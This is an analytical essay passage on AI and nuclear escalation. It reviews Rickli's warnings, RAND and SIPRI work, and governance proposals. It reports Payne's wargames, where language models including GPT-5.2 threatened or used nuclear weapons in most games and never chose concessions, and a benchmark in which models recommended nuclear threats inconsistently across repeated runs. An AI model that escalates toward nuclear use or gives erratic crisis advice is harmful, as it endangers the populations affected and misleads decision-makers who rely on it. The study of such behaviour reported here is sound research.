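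In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Models threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent of the games, and three times a model reached all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

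Payne also built in accidents, which replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. They caused two of the three moves to all-out war. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the program turned them into a full strategic attack. This resembles the accidental escalation Rickli fears, but Payne set the odds of an accident, so the results don't show how often one would happen in reality.

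The rules also rewarded aggression. In each turn the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so making concessions hurt a model's chances of winning. Deadlines had a large effect too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of the eight that had a time limit, mostly by escalating much further. The deadline gave a losing model a reason to gamble, because the side that was behind when it arrived lost for good. It didn't shorten the model's time to think, so these results don't confirm that short decision times are dangerous.

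Payne noted that 21 games were too few to firmly establish every finding and that newer models would soon replace those he tested, as they now have. His models also played leaders, whereas Rickli is concerned with AI that advises them.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what a named country should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. With variations and five repeats of each question, this produced about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers on escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

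Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues, but it used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study. The same model can evidently look cautious or reckless depending on the rules, the opponent and how researchers ask the question. Nazir and Imtiaz go too far when they write that Payne's research proved AI systems do not observe the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

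The more troubling result for a decision-maker is inconsistency, because a president who asked only once would not see that the answer varies. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, they got the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. That may be the kind of inherited bias Rickli had in mind. But countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences may be appropriate. They also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Both studies leave out the person who receives the advice, so neither shows whether an official would follow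 it.

### Could AI help leaders avoid mistakes?

Messmer argues that AI could also make escalation less likely. An AI model in an early-warning system might recognise patterns faster and analyse data more thoroughly than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Rickli predicts the opposite, but Messmer's prediction is the more natural one for missile detection alone.

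Fewer false alarms would also reduce the danger, but perhaps by less than the drop in their number. The danger depends on both the number of false alarms and how likely someone is to act on each one. If better software cut false alarms to a tenth but made officers twenty times as likely to act on one, the danger would double. Petrov was sceptical partly because his system was unproven, and officers would be less likely to doubt a system with an excellent record.

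Messmer also recognises that there is very little data from nuclear crises to learn from, and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to how rivals behave in a crisis. According to the SIPRI paper, AI may predict well where a ballistic missile will land, because physics governs its path, but it is much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends. Rickli's warning therefore applies more strongly to software that interprets a rival's behaviour than to software that tracks objects in the sky.

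Others think AI is most useful well before a crisis. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay accepts that the simulations at King's College London, where Payne works, reveal little about real escalation, but thinks more realistic ones could help people examine their assumptions. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran hundreds of simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The simulated sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, rather than when their survival was at stake, and nuclear use usually stayed limited.

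Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players and takes this as corroboration. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model had already received insights from wargames. Nazir and Imtiaz also object that if a pre-emptive strike comes out best in six simulations out of ten, planners may apply that figure to a real crisis, and an option that once seemed unthinkable may start to look normal. The risk is greatest if planners treat the results as forecasts, which Keay tells them not to do.

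Nazir and Imtiaz also describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which unusual data would make a nuclear warning system slow down instead of raising the alarm faster. This would build into the software the kind of caution that Petrov exercised through his own judgement. A government that relies on launch on warning might not accept the delay.

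## Why would states race and automate despite the danger?

Whether a government would accept a slower, safer warning system depends on how much it fears its rivals, and Rickli thinks AI could raise that fear beyond what the facts justify. He writes in the SIPRI volume that deterrence is psychological because it depends on what each side believes about the other's capabilities and intentions. Overrating a rival's AI can therefore be destabilising in itself. He ranks this danger highest at present because it can arise before anyone has a working system.

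Rickli took the idea from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper based on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Geist and Lohn argued that adversaries' beliefs about AI matter at least as much for nuclear strategy as what the technology can actually do. One of their main examples was tracking mobile launchers. A launcher can keep moving while a missile is in flight, so even an attacker who knew its exact location might need three large warheads, fired from ten minutes away, to be confident of destroying it. They thought AI might make such attacks plausible enough to frighten people but still unreliable, and that this could be more dangerous than a capability that fully works.

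The specialists disagreed about how good the tracking would get. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could let states find and target each other's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that generate fakes, thought states could use such fakes to fool the trackers. The groups were small, but their conclusions suggest that people who know nuclear weapons best may be readier to believe in AI than people who know its weaknesses. Geist, whose book on the subject, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, came out in 2023, has since argued that AI could help deterrence by improving deception.

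A frightened government may also become more cautious. Geist and Lohn point out that a country might back down in a crisis merely because it suspects that its rival could destroy its nuclear forces. Rickli doesn't consider this possibility. Backing down would make war less likely in that crisis, but it would give the government a strong reason to arm itself before the next one.

### Putin's underwater drone

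Rickli's main example of how misperceptions arise is a March 2018 speech in which Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had developed uncrewed underwater vehicles that could cross oceans at extreme depths, travel several times faster than submarines and carry nuclear warheads. He said nothing in the world could withstand them. Sea trials of the vehicle, by then named Poseidon, reportedly began that July, but outsiders could only speculate about the results. Horowitz (2026) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people still disagreed about whether the weapon existed.

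Poseidon is a poor example for Rickli's argument. In the passage he quotes, Putin boasts about its speed, depth and quietness and doesn't mention AI. Poseidon also isn't designed to find missiles or submarines, so overrating it would give the United States little reason to fear a disarming first strike.

Rickli's other example is better, though he barely explains it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended protecting American submarines by adding autonomous underwater vehicles and sensor networks. A Russian admiral could easily mistake this equipment for a system meant to hunt Russian submarines.

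Geist and Lohn use Poseidon, which they knew as Status-6, as an example of Russian fear producing a weapon that frightened Americans. In their view, Russia was developing it because it feared American missile defences and the American ability to target its nuclear forces. AI was only part of what Russia feared. The weapon needed some autonomy because it is hard to communicate with a vehicle deep underwater. Russian television revealed it in November 2015, in a supposedly accidental leak. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, though it was probably a last resort for retaliation.

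### How a mistaken belief could start a build-up

Imagine a country with 100 mobile launchers that needs 20 of them to survive an attack. Its rival's surveillance is mediocre, so 60 would survive. But the country's generals have heard alarming things about the rival's AI and believe only five would.

They might ask for more launchers. If they expect one in twenty to survive, they need 400 to be left with 20. At the true rate, 240 of the 400 would survive, twelve times as many as the country needs. The rival knows how poor its own surveillance is, so it can't see why anyone would need 300 more launchers for defence, and it may start building too.

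The generals could instead disperse the launchers they have. This is cheaper, but it makes the launchers harder to guard and in a crisis can look like preparation for war. Or they could respond to a capability their rival doesn't have by adopting launch on warning, which would make the country far more vulnerable to false alarms.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), describes a real proposal that follows similar reasoning. In a 2024 report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended road-mobile missiles for the United States, partly because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. Yet Stefanick and Sanchez, who studied the detection problem closely, expect submarines like these to stay hidden for years. The Livermore recommendation is only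 a proposal, but it shows how fear of a future capability can become an argument for a new nuclear weapon today.

It is harder to show that AI is driving the build-ups already under way. Su and colleagues write that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, partly because of emerging technologies such as AI. Their examples usually have other causes as well. Pakistan, for instance, has worked on missiles with several warheads partly to get past India's missile defences, which use AI but would worry Pakistan even without it.

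### Rickli's evidence for an arms race

Rickli writes that no one should still doubt that an AI arms race is looming. He points out that several military powers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had blocked progress towards a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks. In 2016 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomy. The following year, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

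This is good evidence that governments were competing over AI, but not that they were racing in nuclear weapons. China's goal covered AI in general, and a government can oppose a ban without rushing to build the weapon. The Defense Science Board's advice is the most revealing, because one of its reasons for moving faster was to stay ahead of adversaries who would also exploit autonomy. If every government reasons this way, a race can continue even if they would all prefer to stop.

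Rickli's pessimism about the Geneva talks has proved justified so far. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the treaty's 128 member states met there again in November 2026 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

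### Cheap software and armed groups

Rickli expects armed groups to join this race as well as states. New technologies are expensive to develop, but their price falls sharply once companies sell them. Software could spread even faster, because much of it is open source and copying it costs almost nothing. He cites armed drones as a precedent, since they first appeared during the Vietnam War and reached armed groups about four decades later. During the battle for Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fitted drones with 40-millimetre grenades and killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in one week.

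Mosul shows that armed groups can turn cheap technology into effective weapons, but we can learn little from it about nuclear deterrence. A group could copy a program that recognises missile launchers in photographs, but not the satellites that take the photographs or the missiles needed to hit a launcher before it moved. Armed groups are more likely to endanger deterrence by forging information during a crisis.

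States without nuclear weapons are a more serious concern. Su and colleagues argue that AI in conventional weapons gives these states new ways to disrupt a nuclear power's forces, and that nuclear powers have begun to account for this in their doctrines. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers is a much better example of such disruption than Islamic State's grenades.

### From fear to automation

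Rickli found no nuclear power planning autonomous nuclear weapons, though he thought AI might enter nuclear command or surveillance systems. This seems inconsistent with his account of Poseidon on the previous page. He presumably means weapons that decide for themselves whether to attack, rather than weapons that steer themselves after a human has launched them.

He also doesn't explain why fear of a rival's AI would make a government automate its own forces. The volume's executive summary, which Rickli did not write, comes closer to an explanation. It warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation.

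Horowitz argues that a government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait before responding, so it gains little from automation. A government that expects to lose its leaders or missiles within minutes may prefer a fast but unreliable machine to the risk of not retaliating at all. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders.

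On this reasoning, Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States would be. He adds that autocrats may want machines to replace soldiers who could refuse an order to launch.

Horowitz acknowledges that little evidence exists to test any of this, and he takes the opposing arguments seriously. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide. An insecure government also has reason to be careful, because firing by mistake at a stronger rival would bring about the destruction it fears.

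How far a government trusts its own AI also matters. Horowitz suggests that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. The danger is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to start using a system that still has serious flaws. This makes Rickli's argument more worrying, because the same hype could lead a government to exaggerate the threat from its rival's AI and put too much faith in its own automated response.

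Su and colleagues point to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as a possible example. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

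That incentive comes mainly from the missile's speed and the short distance between the two countries, and would exist even if the missile had no AI. Su and colleagues don't report that Pakistan has decided to automate anything. They describe signs that China and India may be moving towards launch on warning, but note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems this would require.

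### Would candour help?

Rickli urges the nuclear powers to make it their highest priority to communicate "clearly and accurately" about their AI capabilities. But honesty would reassure a state only if its rival lacked the capability it feared. In the example of the 100 launchers, it would help if the rival could convince the generals that 60 would survive. If the rival could destroy 95, an honest statement would confirm the generals' fears.

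A denial is also hard to believe, because a rival that had the capability would probably deny it too. To be convincing, the rival might have to reveal what its sensors can and cannot see, which the generals could then use to hide the 40 exposed launchers. A weaker country may instead exaggerate what its weapons can do, hoping to deter an attack.

Horowitz recognises that disclosure might expose military secrets or help an adversary make its own AI more reliable. He thinks states could more easily share methods that make AI safer without making it more capable, but admits it is unclear how this would work technically. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. States would share information about their deployed systems, so that rivals would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Horowitz asks for much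 less here than Rickli does, which makes this proposal more realistic.

Geist and Lohn consider a much bolder form of openness, in which a government would share its decision-support system with its adversary. The adversary could then see which actions would lead to escalation and take them by accident less often. But it could also deliberately go right up to the threshold for escalation, or study the software to learn how to fool it.

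Rickli also proposes a new kind of arms control that would cover both conventional and nuclear weapons and deal with their spread to smaller powers and armed groups. He doesn't say how it would work. Most participants in RAND's final workshop doubted that governments could control AI itself, but participants in an earlier workshop noted that governments could monitor the sensors AI depends on.

Geist and Lohn add that an attack on mobile launchers would need weapons based nearby. Rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and check each other's compliance, however good the software became. Such an agreement would do nothing about armed groups, but it would address the danger to deterrence more directly than trying to count algorithms.

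### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had already made a similar commitment in 2022. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025), published almost a year after the Biden–Xi meeting, described both Washington and Beijing as still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

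Messmer suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or asking their leaders to make separate statements if a joint one is too difficult. Horowitz thinks the least secure countries are the most likely to automate, and expects them to be the least willing to join.

Such promises also do little to reduce the dangers that concern Rickli most. He already thought governments would leave the launch decision to humans. A president who ordered a nuclear strike on mistaken AI advice would still have kept the promise. Su and colleagues note that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human control. Extending the promise to early warning and decision-support systems would make it more useful but harder to verify.

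Messmer also calls for new talks among the nuclear-armed states about how they see AI's role in their forces. This is close to what Rickli recommended, and some such talks have happened unofficially. In July 2024 GCSP, Rickli's institution, published a summary of an online meeting on AI and nuclear weapons for experts from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Unofficial talks can correct some misunderstandings, but the experts can't make commitments for their governments or reveal military secrets.

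In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates issued what became known as the Rome Declaration, after meeting for two days with scientists, policy experts and religious leaders at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The laureates warned that "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race" during a worsening nuclear one (quoted in nuclear-news, *Nobel Laureates warn about AI and nuclear weapons*, 2026). The declaration may put pressure on governments, but it doesn't bind them.

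### Rickli's later views

Rickli's emphasis had shifted by September 2025, when Sievers interviewed him. He was still concerned with decision support, now including AI agents that advise commanders, and he described technology as an actor in war. But he put the most weight on information warfare and cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how people think. In 2019 he had feared that hype and boasting would lead governments to misjudge each other's AI. An adversary could also cause such a mistake deliberately, for example by forging evidence that a rival had learned to track submarines.
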